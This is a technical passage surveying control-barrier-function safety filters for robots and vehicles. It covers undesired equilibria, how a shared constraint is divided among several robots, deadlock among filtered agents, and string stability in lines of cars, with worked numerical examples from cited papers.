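Alternatively, the engineer can choose a safe set that the nominal policy never leaves. If $V$ is a Lyapunov function for the nominal system, the states with $V \le c$ form such a set. The filter never has to act inside this set, so it creates no undesired equilibria there. In the disc example with the velocity $-x$, $V = \tfrac12\lVert x\rVert^2$ falls along every trajectory, and the largest such set that stays out of the disc is a circle of radius 2 around the goal. With the original safe set, the filtered system reaches the goal from every safe start except those on the axis behind the disc. The smaller set would exclude nearly all the starts that reach the goal.

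The same gap affects estimates of the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the system provably reaches the goal. Operators can use an estimate to choose a safe starting state without changing the filter. Tan and Dimarogonas (2021), in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, discuss a condition of this type by Cortez and Dimarogonas, which tests whether the barrier and Lyapunov conditions are compatible. They call it conservative and say that it remains difficult to check for general nonlinear systems. An estimate also gives no information about starting states outside it, and simulations by Chen and colleagues suggest that engineers would have to recompute it after every change to the barrier.

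### Adding a Lyapunov condition

A filter can also explicitly require progress toward the goal. Ames and colleagues define a control Lyapunov function as a function $V$ that is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, with an action available in every state that makes $V$ fall at a required rate. Any Lipschitz continuous controller that always picks such an action brings the system to the goal. Adding this requirement on $V$ to the quadratic program, beside the barrier condition, seems natural.

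In the disc example, no action satisfies both conditions at $(4, 0)$. With $V = \tfrac12\lVert x\rVert^2$, making $V$ fall requires $u_1 < 0$, while the barrier requires $u_1 \ge 0$. The program no longer has its undesired equilibrium there, but near that point it can meet both conditions only with actions that grow without limit as the agent gets closer. If $V$ must fall at a rate of at least $V$, the slowest admissible speed along the edge is about 15 at an angle of 10° and about 153 at 1°. The direction of the action also flips across the axis.

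Engineers therefore usually make the Lyapunov condition soft, as in the 2016 program of Ames and colleagues. With $\delta$ for the shortfall, the program minimises

$$\tfrac12\lVert u\rVert^2+\tfrac12p\,\delta^2$$

and must still satisfy the barrier condition exactly. Such a program always has a solution when the barrier is valid, but Tan and Dimarogonas show that it can create undesired equilibria even in the interior of the safe set, where an ordinary filter creates none.

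One of their examples is the system $dx/dt = x + u$ in the plane, again with $V = \tfrac12\lVert x\rVert^2$ and a required rate of $V$. Close to the goal, the squared shortfall shrinks with the fourth power of the distance, while the squared action needed to avoid it shrinks only with the second power, so accepting the shortfall carries a smaller penalty than acting. The agent settles at a distance of $\sqrt{2/p}$ from the goal, which is 1.4 for $p = 1$ and 0.14 for $p = 100$.

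Increasing the penalty $p$ does not always help. In a second example, the goal is the only equilibrium in the interior when $p$ is below about 0.15, and one of three above it. The simulated trajectories ended at two undesired points on the edge at $p = 0.1$, and in the interior at $p = 1$ and $p = 10$. Tuning $p$ only moved the problem from the edge to the interior, even though the unfiltered system has a controller that stabilises it.

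Tan and Dimarogonas propose to write the action as $u = u_{\text{nom}} + u'$ and let the program minimise the correction $u'$ instead of the whole action. If the nominal controller already satisfies the Lyapunov condition, then $u' = 0$ does as well, and away from the edge the program has no reason to accept a shortfall. They report that this change

- keeps the safe set forward invariant,
- makes the goal locally asymptotically stable,
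- removes all undesired equilibria from the interior and one type from the edge.

The modified program needs almost no extra computation, but it requires a suitable nominal controller, and the resulting design offers roughly what an ordinary safety filter does. The equilibrium behind the disc can remain. For topological reasons, no continuous program can steer the agent around a bounded obstacle to the goal from every starting point.

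Reis and colleagues go further by adding a constraint meant to exclude all undesired equilibria from the edge, which they illustrate with a collision-free controller. Tan and Dimarogonas object that this design assumes, without proof, that the enlarged program has a solution. The topological argument is a reason to take this objection seriously. If the obstacle is bounded and the controller is continuous, at least one starting point will not lead to the goal even if every undesired equilibrium is removed, perhaps because it leads into a limit cycle.

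### Switching, with and without memory

The remaining option is to give up continuous feedback. For the disc, a simple switching rule would send the agent around the upper side if $x_2$ is positive and around the lower side otherwise. Without noise, this gets the agent past the disc from every starting point, but if the measured position is noisy, an agent near the axis may receive opposite commands from one moment to the next and make little progress.

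A hybrid rule avoids this by adding memory. When the agent comes close to the back of the disc, the rule picks a side and stores that choice until the agent has cleared the obstacle, so small measurement errors can no longer reverse it. Two agents at the same position may move differently if they have stored different sides, so the topological argument no longer applies to position alone.

The engineer then also has to prove that the agent makes progress in each mode, that every mode respects the barrier, and that the rule cannot keep switching forever. The update rules P and Q at the start showed that two modes can each be stable and still diverge when they alternate. Unlike an ordinary projection, the filter also needs a way to find a route around the obstacle. It can still be deterministic, but replaying its decisions requires a log of the stored side as well as the state and the proposal.

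## Dividing a shared safety constraint among several agents

Suppose ten agents share a budget of 100, have already used 60 of it, and each request another 10. If each agent has its own filter that checks only that agent's request, every filter calculates a total of 70 and approves the request, but the actual total reaches 160. The budget is a coupled constraint, so whether one request is admissible depends on the other nine, which its filter doesn't check.

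A central filter receives all ten requests and projects the joint action, here the list of ten amounts, onto the nearest list that adds up to at most 40, which gives each agent 4. Ten decentralised filters can enforce the same limit without access to each other's requests if each caps its agent at a fixed share of 4. But if one agent requests 10 and the others request nothing, the central filter allows the full 10, while the decentralised filter cuts it to 4 even though 40 is available.

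Handling requests one at a time and updating the balance after each would also work for a budget. Robots in a shared space all move at once, so they need one of the other two designs.

### Two robots and a minimum distance

Two robots at positions $p_1$ and $p_2$ have to stay at least 1 m apart, and their actions are their velocities $u_1$ and $u_2$. The barrier is $h = \lVert p_1-p_2\rVert^2-1$. With $\alpha(h) = \alpha h$, the barrier condition becomes

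$$2(p_1-p_2)\cdot(u_1-u_2)\ \ge\ -\alpha h$$

Neither robot can check this alone, because it contains both actions. But the left-hand side is a sum of one term for each robot, so each can take half of the allowed decrease:

$$2(p_1-p_2)\cdot u_1\ \ge\ -\tfrac12\alpha h, \qquad -2(p_1-p_2)\cdot u_2\ \ge\ -\tfrac12\alpha h$$

Adding the two inequalities gives back the original condition. Each robot now needs only the two positions and its own action.

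At a separation of 2 m, $h$ is 3. With $\alpha = 1$ per second, $h$ may fall at a rate of up to 3, so each robot's half is 1.5. A robot driving straight at the other at speed $a$ lowers $h$ at a rate of $4a$, so each may approach at up to 0.375 m/s. The table compares this equal split with a central filter that projects both velocities together. Positive speeds are towards the other robot, and negative speeds are away from it.

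| Proposed speeds (m/s) | Central filter executes | Equal shares execute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.375 and 0.375 | 0.375 and 0.375 |
| 0.75 and 0 | 0.75 and 0 | 0.375 and 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.875 and −0.125 | 0.375 and 0 |
| 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 | 0.375 and −1 |

In the second row, the joint action is safe, but the split rules it out because one robot exceeds its share while the other leaves its share unused. The third row shows an odd effect of central filters. The second robot had no planned movement, but the filter makes it back away so that the filter can change the first robot's action less.

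In the last row, one robot follows another at the same speed. The gap between them isn't shrinking, yet the split slows the follower to 0.375 m/s. The follower drops back until, at a distance of about 4.2 m, its share allows 1 m/s.

*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) calls this kind of rejection "the price of exchanging no controls". It proves that, with its own filter, any shares that add up to 1 keep the vehicles safe, as long as both vehicles in a pair compute their limits from the same broadcast states. The choice of shares affects only how much freedom each vehicle has.

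### From one pair to a hundred robots

Ten robots form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems*, worked out how to filter groups of this size when the robots have limited acceleration. For each pair, they use the barrier

$$h_{ij} = \sqrt{2(a_i+a_j)\bigl(\lVert p_i-p_j\rVert-D_s\bigr)}\;-\;c_{ij}$$

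where $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the acceleration limits, $D_s$ is the minimum distance and $c_{ij}$ is the speed at which the gap is closing. The square root is the highest closing speed that the two robots can cancel in time if both brake. This is the stopping-distance barrier from earlier, applied to relative motion. Wang and colleagues call the resulting set of constraints safety barrier certificates.

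For a hundred robots in the plane, a central quadratic program has 200 unknowns and 4,950 constraints. If the robots split each constraint, every robot solves its own program with two unknowns and at most 99 constraints. Most of these are unnecessary, because two robots that are far enough apart satisfy their constraint whatever they do in the next instant. Wang and colleagues prove that a robot can ignore every other robot beyond a certain radius. For identical robots with a top speed of 1 m/s, an acceleration limit of 1 m/s² and a minimum distance of 0.5 m, their formula gives a radius of about 3.7 m if $h$ may fall at a rate of $h^3$, and about 2.4 m if it may fall ten times as fast. The work per robot then depends on how crowded its surroundings are rather than the size of the group.

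They measured the average computing time per step on a laptop, with neighbourhoods in both designs:

| Filter | 20 robots | 60 robots | 100 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 11.8 ms | 28.8 ms | 238.3 ms |
| Decentralised | 6.0 ms | 6.0 ms | 8.1 ms |

The drawback of the decentralised filter is that the robots move more slowly. In a simulation, 20 robots started on a circle and each had to reach the opposite side, so their nominal controllers sent them all through the centre. Every robot arrived without a collision under both filters. With the central filter, the robots had cleared the crowded middle by step 1,000, whereas the last snapshot of the decentralised run is from step 5,000. This is only a rough comparison because the decentralised robots also had differing controller gains, but Wang and colleagues also report that these robots were much slower near one another.

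They then ran the decentralised filter on real wheeled robots. Eight robots swapped places in a confined workspace within about 15 seconds, and five drove in formation past static obstacles, though the formation bent where the filter intervened. *The Robotarium* (2016) describes a testbed that outside researchers operate remotely with their own commands. The testbed uses the same certificates to prevent collisions, and ten of its robots swapped positions in a demonstration. These experiments show that the method works on hardware with controllers written to cause collisions, but there are too few experiments to estimate a violation rate.

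### Shares that fit the robots

Dividing a constraint equally can require more braking than one of the robots can deliver. Suppose two robots must brake by a combined 3 m/s², and their limits are 1 and 3 m/s². Equal shares require 1.5 m/s² from each, which exceeds the first robot's limit. Wang and colleagues therefore divide each constraint in proportion to the robots' acceleration limits, which gives 0.75 and 2.25 m/s². In an earlier paper, *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2016), they tested certificates for mixed teams on one Magellan Pro robot and three smaller Khepera III robots.

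A robot's ability to get out of the way also depends on direction. *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (2026) measures how hard each robot can accelerate along the line between the two robots, and uses this to derive the range of shares that both can fulfil. In the example, the clumsy robot's share can lie anywhere between zero and a third. The method picks a share that favours progress towards the goals and clips it to this range.

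Another option is to make one robot in each pair responsible for the whole constraint, which halves the number of checks. *Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility Allocation* (2026) assigns this role by a central optimisation, and *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (2025) uses an auction among the agents. The responsible robot has to estimate what its neighbour will do. The safety proof for the central version holds only if the robot never underestimates how strongly its neighbour accelerates towards it.

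None of these rules recovers the full freedom of a central filter, since the best division depends on what each robot wants to do at that moment. Mestres, Nieto-Granda and Cortés (2024), in *Distributed Safe Navigation of Multi-Agent Systems using Control Barrier Function-Based Controllers*, let the robots adjust their shares by communicating. For the two robots 2 m apart, with approach speeds $a$ and $b$, their method amounts to

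$$a \le 0.375 + y, \qquad b \le 0.375 - y$$

The robots update $y$ as they exchange messages. Adding the inequalities always gives $a+b \le 0.75$, so the pair is safe throughout the exchange. If only the first robot needs to move, $y$ rises towards 0.375, and that robot can eventually drive at almost 0.75 m/s.

The safety result holds at any speed of communication, provided every robot's program has a solution for all states and all values of the shares. This is a strong assumption, though Mestres and colleagues argue that in practice a solution often exists when the shares are close to the best ones. They also prove that the actions stay close to the central solution and that the group settles near its goal, but this requires that the shares start near their best values and adapt much faster than the robots move. It also requires that the central filter preserve stability, which is far from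 certain, as the previous section showed.

Mestres and colleagues tested their method on five simulated robots in a field of obstacles, three simulated robots moving between rooms, and three real robots. All completed their routes in formation without collisions, although some other sequences of waypoints led to deadlocks near obstacles. They cite an earlier distributed method by Tan and Dimarogonas (2022), which also satisfies the constraints throughout the computation but covers only quadratic programs whose constraints meet certain conditions.

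### When the constraints conflict

With three or more robots, each constraint may have a solution even though all of them together have none. Bad shares can also produce a conflict that the group as a whole does not have. Take three robots A, B and C in a row, and suppose the barriers require

$$u_B-u_A \ge 1, \qquad u_C-u_B \ge 1$$

where the actions are accelerations to the right. If A accelerates to the left at 1 m/s², C to the right at 1 m/s², and B does nothing, both constraints hold. With equal shares, however, B must accelerate to the right by at least 0.5 to get away from A and to the left by at least 0.5 to get away from C. Its program has no solution, however strong its motors are. If A and C take full responsibility instead, the conflict disappears.

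Sah and Keshavan (2026), in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, give a test for whether the group has a joint solution. They put weights on the constraints, add up what the weighted constraints demand, and compare this with the most that the motors could supply. A joint solution exists exactly when supply covers demand for every choice of weights. In the example, let every robot accelerate at up to $L$ in either direction, and let the weights be $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. The demand is 1, and the supply is

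$$\lambda L + |2\lambda-1|\,L + (1-\lambda)L = L\,(1+|2\lambda-1|)$$

with one term each for A, B and C. The supply is smallest at $\lambda = \tfrac12$, where it equals $L$, so the constraints are compatible if $L$ is at least 1. B's term is zero there, because its two duties cancel. An engineer who wants more reserve should therefore give A and C stronger motors, since a stronger B would not help. Tuning $\alpha$ changes only the demand side.

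The same calculation yields a rule for dividing responsibility that maximises the worst-off robot's margin. In 320 paired simulations, the rule cut the share of control steps without a solution from roughly 50% to 6.2%, and the number of runs with a safety violation from 118 to 24 out of 160 (15%). One reason for the remaining violations may be that the test covers only the present instant, as Sah and Keshavan point out, and a joint solution now doesn't ensure one later.

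Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, explain how a group of agents can get into such a conflict. A car at 20 m/s is 30 m behind a broken-down truck and needs 40 m to stop, so it can avoid the truck only by swerving into the left lane. A van is beside it in that lane, and the car can avoid the van by staying in its own. The car is therefore safe with respect to each vehicle alone, but if the van stays alongside, the car will hit one of them. Researchers call this state a leaky corner. It belongs to every pairwise safe set, but no action can satisfy all the constraints from there on.

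Choi and colleagues say that finding leaky corners without redoing the safety analysis for the group is an open problem, and that redoing it for every possible combination of agents takes too much computation. They note that airliners' collision-avoidance systems rely on traffic planning to ensure that no more than two aircraft are ever in the same conflict. Their own method similarly trains a policy to avoid crowded encounters, so the filter rarely has to resolve one.

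When a robot's program has no solution, Wang and colleagues have the robot brake as hard as it can, stop, and wait until a solution exists again. The original barrier only ensures that two robots can bring their relative speed to zero, so the paper replaces it with a stricter one that leaves room for both to stop completely. In a simulation with two robots, the stricter filter intervened for 5.4 seconds in total, compared with 4.5 for the ordinary decentralised filter. A third version, which can loosen the barrier condition for a penalty, intervened for only 2.9 seconds but does not ensure that a solution exists.

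### When an agent does not run the filter

The split between the two robots works only if both respect it. Suppose the second robot has no filter and drives toward the first at 1 m/s. The first robot's share of the constraint lowers its permitted approach speed as the gap narrows, and at a separation of 1 m it has to stand still. Its share does not require it to retreat before the minimum distance is broken, so the second robot breaks the constraint even though the first robot's filter has worked as designed.

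A robot can protect itself by assuming the worst. Suppose the other robot can move at up to 1 m/s, so the first must allow for an approach at that speed. At a separation of 2 m, the constraint allows the gap to close at up to 0.75 m/s, so the first robot has to back away at 0.25 m/s, even if the other is parked. It can never come closer to a parked robot than about 2.4 m, although 1 m would be safe. *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026) uses this approach for uncrewed boats in fleets where some vessels may not cooperate. Each boat assumes that every other boat will choose the worst possible control input. Retreat requires free space and enough speed, so a boat between two faster hostile ones may still have no action that satisfies the constraint.

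In *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems*, Lederer, Noorani and Krause (2025) combine a worst-case filter with a cooperative fallback. Their agents know each other's states but not each other's actions, and the dynamics are noisy and only partly known. They first train a safe policy, whose expected future cost $V(x)$ is high where violations are likely. The barrier is $h = \xi - V$ for a threshold $\xi$.

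Since the next state is random, so is the next value of $h$. The filter evaluates it with a cautious average,

$$-\frac1\beta\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\beta h}\right]$$

which gives more weight to bad outcomes as $\beta$ grows. If $h$ is equally likely to be 1 or −1, the ordinary average is 0, but the cautious one is −0.43 for $\beta = 1$ and −0.86 for $\beta = 5$. This value must be at least $\alpha h(x) + \varepsilon$, where $h(x)$ is the present value, $\alpha$ is a fraction between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon$ is an extra margin.

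The worst-case filter allows only actions that meet this condition whatever the other agents do, and picks the one closest to the proposal. If just one agent finds and executes such an action, the condition holds for the whole group, but such an action may not exist.

The proximity filter always has a solution. It keeps each agent's action $u_i$ close to the action that the safe policy would take:

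$$\lVert u_i-\pi_{\text{safe},i}(x)\rVert \le \frac{\Delta(x)}{M L}$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the margin by which the safe policy meets the condition, $M$ is the number of agents, and $L$ is a bound on how much an agent's action can change $h$. Each agent may use at most $1/M$ of the margin, so the group cannot exceed it as long as every agent complies.

Each agent uses the worst-case filter if that filter has a solution and the proximity filter otherwise. The agents don't need to coordinate the switch. If at least one agent has a worst-case solution and executes it, everyone is protected, even if the other agents ignore their filters. If no agent has a worst-case solution, they all use the proximity filter, and the guarantee no longer holds if even one of them ignores it.

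Lederer and colleagues prove that the group stays safe for $K$ steps from a state $x_0$ with a probability of at least

$$\left(1-e^{-\beta(\alpha h(x_0)+\varepsilon)}\right)\left(1-e^{-\beta\varepsilon}\right)^{K-1}$$

If the system starts at the edge of the safe region, where $h = 0$, and runs for 100 steps, the formula gives 51% for $\beta\varepsilon = 5$ and 99.5% for $\beta\varepsilon = 10$. But the simulations use $\varepsilon = 0$, which makes the second factor zero, so the formula guarantees nothing beyond the first step. Lederer and colleagues also tuned the proximity limit to 0.05 by hand instead of computing it from $\Delta$ and $L$. The results therefore show how the filter performs in two examples but do not test the guarantee.

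In the first example, springs connect two agents to a shared mass. The agents have to bring the mass to position 1.75 while all three stay between −2 and 2. Over 20 runs with $\beta = 1$, the nominal policy overshot and often broke the limits. The filter slowed the agents down and kept them within the limits with high probability. The worst-case filter was used most of the time, and it lacked a solution mainly when an agent was close to a limit. Rewards and violations closely matched those of a central filter over a range of thresholds $\xi$.

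In the second example, two, three or four agents on a line all head for the same point but have to stay 0.2 apart. Averaged over 10 runs, violations fell as $\beta$ increased for every group size, but rose with the number of agents. The extra caution from a higher $\beta$ barely affected how closely two or three agents tracked their target, but made four agents track it less closely. Lederer and colleagues say the method suits only small groups, because every agent has to know the state of all the others and the worst-case search quickly becomes harder as agents join.

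## Deadlock and amplified disturbances in groups of filtered agents

Two robots stand on a line at −2 m and 2 m, and each has to reach the other's starting position. They must stay at least 1 m apart, and each robot's filter enforces half of this shared constraint. Before filtering, each policy sets a speed in m/s equal to the robot's remaining distance in metres, so both robots would start by driving towards each other at 4 m/s.

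With $\alpha = 1$ per second, the filters lower this to 0.94 m/s at the start and to 0.05 m/s when the robots are 1.1 m apart. After five seconds the gap is 1.05 m, and the robots come to rest at −0.5 and 0.5. Each policy still outputs 2.5 m/s there, but each filter reduces it to zero, so neither robot ever reaches its destination, although the violation rate is zero.

Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, prove that two such robots always deadlock if their starting positions and goals lie on one line and each goal lies beyond the other robot. Making one robot more aggressive doesn't prevent the deadlock. Its filter intervenes earlier than the other's, and the pair may stop at a different place on the line.

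### Why two robots usually get past each other

Let $r = p_1 - p_2$ be the position of the first robot relative to the second. It starts at $(-4, 0)$ and has to reach $(4, 0)$, and the disc of radius 1 around the origin is forbidden. This is the same problem as the earlier example of a single agent with a disc in its way. The formula from that example gives a growth rate of $5 - 1 = 4$ per second for a small sideways offset at the disc, so the deadlock is a saddle. If one robot starts 1 cm to the side, the two move around each other and are side by side after about 3.3 seconds.

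In *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2019), the deadlocked states of two robots form a set of measure zero, so a random start would almost never hit one exactly. Consistent with this, the wheeled robots in the laboratory tests deadlocked only if they faced each other in perfect alignment. This was so hard to arrange that the researchers started the robots in the deadlocked positions instead.

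### Why three robots may stay stuck

Three robots can block one another much more robustly. Grover and colleagues describe a deadlock as a balance of forces: the goal pulls a robot forward, and the neighbours at the minimum distance push it back. Under the filter, a robot stands still exactly when its proposed velocity is a positively weighted sum of the directions to those neighbours.

A robot with one neighbour at the minimum distance gets stuck only if its goal lies exactly behind that neighbour. If two neighbours are at that distance, it gets stuck when its goal lies in any direction between them. For example, if three robots stand in a triangle with sides of 1 m, and each has its goal 2 m from the centre on the opposite side, each robot sees its two neighbours 60° apart. It therefore stays put even if the direction to its goal is almost 30° off the centre line. Turning the whole triangle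 by 38° without moving the goals would still leave all three robots stuck, so a small nudge does not free them.

A central filter would let these robots escape the deadlock. Rotating the triangle keeps all the distances the same, so the joint constraints allow it, and a small rotation grows until the robots are free. The equal split forbids this rotation because each robot would have to move towards one neighbour, and its own filter does not assume that the neighbour will move away at the same rate.

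Grover and colleagues (2022) prove that three robots with equal gains deadlock if they start from the corners of an equilateral triangle with goals on the opposite sides. They also report an experiment in which three real Khepera robots got stuck and someone had to intervene by hand.

The number of ways to get stuck rises quickly. Grover and colleagues count the patterns of robots at the minimum distance that a deadlock could have, treating the robots as distinguishable. There is one pattern for two robots, four for three and 18 for four. Their lower bound for $N \ge 3$ robots,

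$$\tfrac12(N+1)(N-1)!$$

comes to almost two million for ten. This shows how hard it would be to analyse every case, but a group may rarely or never reach most of these patterns.

### How often groups get stuck

Jankovic and Santillo (2020), in *Collision Avoidance and Liveness of Multi-agent Systems with CBF-based Controllers*, measured how often this happens. They simulated five discs of radius 2 inside a circle of radius 11. Each disc controlled its acceleration and had a random start and destination. They ran every policy for 100 seconds from each of the same 100 starting arrangements.

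One policy was a central filter. In two others, each agent filtered only its own action and took either full or half responsibility for each constraint. In the remaining two, each agent calculated safe actions for all the agents and executed its own. In one of these, PCCA, each agent also compared its predictions with what the others actually did and corrected for the difference.

The decentralised policies sometimes let discs overlap. With half responsibility, for example, two discs came as much as 0.2 closer than allowed. Jankovic and Santillo therefore repeated the runs, giving each policy a safety margin based on its worst violation.

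| Policy | Gridlocked runs out of 100 | Mean time of the others | Gridlocked with margin | Mean time with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central filter | 0 | 13.0 s | 0 | 13.0 s |
| Own action, full responsibility | 3 | 17.4 s | 11 | 18.0 s |
| Own action, half responsibility | 4 | 17.3 s | 5 | 19.9 s |
| Actions for all, uncorrected | 4 | 14.6 s | 5 | 15.4 s |
| Actions for all, corrected (PCCA) | 0 | 12.8 s | 0 | 12.8 s |

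For the full-responsibility policy, the margin ended the overlaps but raised the number of gridlocked runs from 3 to 11, which shows a conflict between safety and stability. The rise from 4 to 5 for two of the other policies could be due to chance. In about a third of the runs with full or half responsibility, an agent's optimization problem had no solution at some point and the solver returned the least bad action, so these numbers partly reflect infeasibility.

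PCCA did as well as the central filter without any messages between agents, but each agent has to measure or estimate the others' accelerations. There is also no general proof that it keeps more than two agents safe.

A later paper on these policies, *Multiagent Systems With CBF-Based Controllers* (2023), explains the difference using two agents that have to settle who goes first through an intersection. Every policy creates equilibria in which both agents wait. These equilibria are unstable under the policies that avoided gridlock and stable under the others. Engineers normally want stability, but instability is desirable here because it keeps the agents from staying stuck. The triangle fits this explanation, since the standoff is unstable under the central filter and persistent under the equal split.

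A sideways nudge cannot get two robots past each other in a corridor too narrow for them to stand side by side 1 m apart, so one has to wait outside or back out. *LiveNet* (2024) reports that general-purpose navigation methods failed to reach the goal in simulations of such spaces. Methods designed for tight spaces reached it but were 10 to 20 times slower and 4 to 5 times more invasive than the neural network controller the paper proposes.

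### What it costs to break a deadlock

The simplest way to break a deadlock is to nudge the robots randomly whenever they stop. Grover and colleagues object that the filter that led the robots into the deadlock then resumes control, so they can get stuck again. An unfiltered nudge can also violate the safety constraint.

Another option is a traffic rule, such as always steering slightly to the right. This works for two robots meeting head-on if both follow the same rule. If one veers to its right and the other to its left, they move to the same side of the corridor and are still face to face. Jankovic and Santillo left such rules out of their comparison because agents have to agree on a side in advance or communicate.

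In the triangle, a slight bias would not be enough, because each robot has to steer more than 30° away from its goal before its filter lets it move. A robot that always steered 30° to the right of its goal would travel about 15% further even on an empty floor. Applying the bias only near a standoff makes more sense, but the robots then have to recognise one. *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) proposes a framework that detects an undesired equilibrium as the agents approach it.

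A third possibility is to give one agent priority. The controller in *LiveNet* checks whether an agent's straight-line path crosses another's, assuming that the other keeps its speed and heading. If the paths cross, it estimates when each agent will reach the crossing point. The agent due first goes ahead and the other slows down. Suppose one robot is 1 m from a doorway, another is 1.5 m away, and both drive at 0.5 m/s. They would arrive after 2 and 3 seconds, so the second robot yields. The rule delays the second robot but does not affect robots whose paths do not cross. Two robots due at the same moment would need another way to break the tie.

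Grover and colleagues instead end the deadlock with a planned manoeuvre. When a robot has stopped away from its goal, their algorithm suspends the filter and rotates the group about its centre, keeping the robots exactly the minimum distance apart. The pair from the start of this section would make a half-turn, after which each robot could drive straight to its goal. They prove that two robots do not deadlock again, provided their goals are further apart than the minimum distance and their nominal controllers are damped enough not to oscillate. They extend the method to three robots but leave four or more for future work. The rotation needs free floor around the robots and leaves no margin for error in the distance between them.

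Robots can also replan. Grover and colleagues credit Jager and Nebel (2001) with the earliest algorithms for resolving deadlocks among mobile robots. These algorithms insert waiting times into the planned paths to avoid collisions. If the robots still deadlock, the algorithms have each robot's planner compute another path until the deadlock is resolved. Replanning can find a route that a filter would miss, but each robot needs a planner as well as a filter.

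A group can also get into a livelock, in which the agents keep moving but make no progress. This happens when two people meet in a corridor and keep stepping to the same side. It also happened in the hallway simulation described earlier, where the robot kept retreating to its side pocket. A detector that only checks whether the robots have stopped will miss this, so monitoring whether each agent's remaining distance has fallen over a longer period is safer. Grover and colleagues left livelock out of their analysis because they saw no oscillations in their simulations, and Jankovic and Santillo report that all of their unfinished runs were gridlocked. These results are weak evidence that livelock is rare, since both studies used simple robots in open spaces.

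### Disturbances that grow along a line of vehicles

A group can keep moving towards its goal and still amplify disturbances. Suppose the first car in a line slows down by 1 km/h and then speeds up again. If each car behind it multiplies the change by 1.05, the speed of the fiftieth car behind the leader changes by $1.05^{50} \approx 11.5$ km/h. With a factor of 0.95, it changes by less than 0.1 km/h.

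A line of vehicles is string stable if disturbances do not grow as they pass along it. The factor for each car, its gain, depends on how quickly the leader's speed varies, so engineers have to check every frequency. Yu, Zhao and Molnar (2023), in *Safety-Critical Traffic Control by Connected Automated Vehicles*, use a version called head-to-tail string stability. Write $G(j\omega)$ for the ratio of the last vehicle's speed variation to the first vehicle's at frequency $\omega$. The condition is

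$$|G(j\omega)| < 1 \quad\text{for all } \omega > 0$$

Individual cars in between may amplify a disturbance as long as others reduce it enough to compensate. If five human drivers, each with a gain of 1.05, follow an automated car, their combined gain is 1.28, so the automated car has to reduce the disturbance to less than 78% of its original size.

### What a headway filter does to the line

A short calculation shows how a barrier filter affects this. Let $s$ be the gap to the car ahead, $v$ the car's speed, $v_L$ the speed of the car ahead and $T$ the required headway in seconds. The barrier is $h = s - Tv$, with $\alpha(h) = ah$. While the filter is correcting the acceleration $u$, it satisfies the barrier condition with equality:

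$$v_L - v - Tu + a(s - Tv) = 0$$

For small variations around a steady speed, this gives a gain from one car to the next of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+T^2\omega^2}}$$

which is below 1 at every frequency and does not depend on $a$. With a headway of 1 second, a wave that repeats every 10 seconds shrinks by about 15% at each car. A line of cars whose headway filters are all active is therefore string stable, at least if the cars respond instantly.

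Real cars respond with a delay. If the acceleration follows the command after $\sigma$ seconds, the same calculation shows that disturbances still shrink at every frequency if

$$\sigma \le \frac{T}{2(1+aT)}$$

For $T = 1$ s and $a = 1$ per second, the limit is 0.25 seconds. Increasing the headway to 2 seconds raises it to 0.33 seconds, while a steeper barrier with $a = 3$ lowers it to 0.125 seconds. The steeper barrier makes the filter correct later and more abruptly, so it tolerates less delay.

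The condition is sufficient, and a somewhat longer delay may do no harm. But with $T = 1$, $a = 1$ and a delay of 0.4 seconds, a ripple that repeats every 2.5 seconds grows by about 13% per car and more than triples over ten cars. Each car is still stable on its own at this delay, so a test with one car behind a steady leader would not reveal the problem.

The filter can also undo the effect of a controller designed to smooth traffic. In Yu and colleagues' design, one automated car drives ahead of several human drivers and receives their speeds and positions. Its nominal controller responds to the cars behind it as well as the one in front, and sets the car's acceleration so that waves die out by the end of the line. A barrier filter then corrects this acceleration.

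If the filter enforces only the headway, however, the acceleration it executes depends only on the car's own speed, the gap ahead and the speed of the car ahead. The automated car therefore doesn't respond to the cars behind it while the filter is active. With a headway of 1 second, it then reduces a wave to below 0.78 of its original size only if the wave's period is about 8 seconds or less. Slower waves would grow as they pass the five human drivers, although the automated car damps them a little.

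Yu and colleagues also add constraints on the human drivers' gaps. The constraint on the automated car's own gap is hard, while those on the gaps behind it are soft because the car can influence them only indirectly. They report that traffic was string stable and safe in simulations, some of which used recorded trajectories of real vehicles for the lead car. Their frequency condition applies to a linear model of traffic under the nominal controller and doesn't cover a filter that switches on and off, so the evidence for the complete system comes from the simulations.

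Traffic stabilisation and barrier-based safety control have been tested separately on real roads. Yu and colleagues cite experiments in which automated vehicles damped stop-and-go waves, and another in which heavy trucks used barrier-based cruise control. To their knowledge, nobody had previously combined traffic stabilisation with a safety guarantee of this kind.

### A filter that enforces stability

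A filter can also enforce stability directly. *Stability Filters for Receding-Horizon Games* (Tatarenko and Bemporad, 2026) considers several players who act on the same system with different aims, such as electric vehicle owners who charge from one grid. At each step the players compute a generalised Nash equilibrium, a set of plans that satisfies their shared constraints and in which no player can do better by changing only its own plan. They carry out the first action of each plan, then recalculate from the new state. The players' repeated replanning can destabilise a system that would settle down without them.

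The filter replaces the equilibrium plan $S(x)$ with the closest joint plan $u$ that satisfies the shared input constraints and brings the system closer to its resting state $\bar x$:

$$\min_{u\in Z}\ \tfrac12\lVert u-S(x)\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad V(x^+-\bar x)\le\rho\,V(x-\bar x)$$

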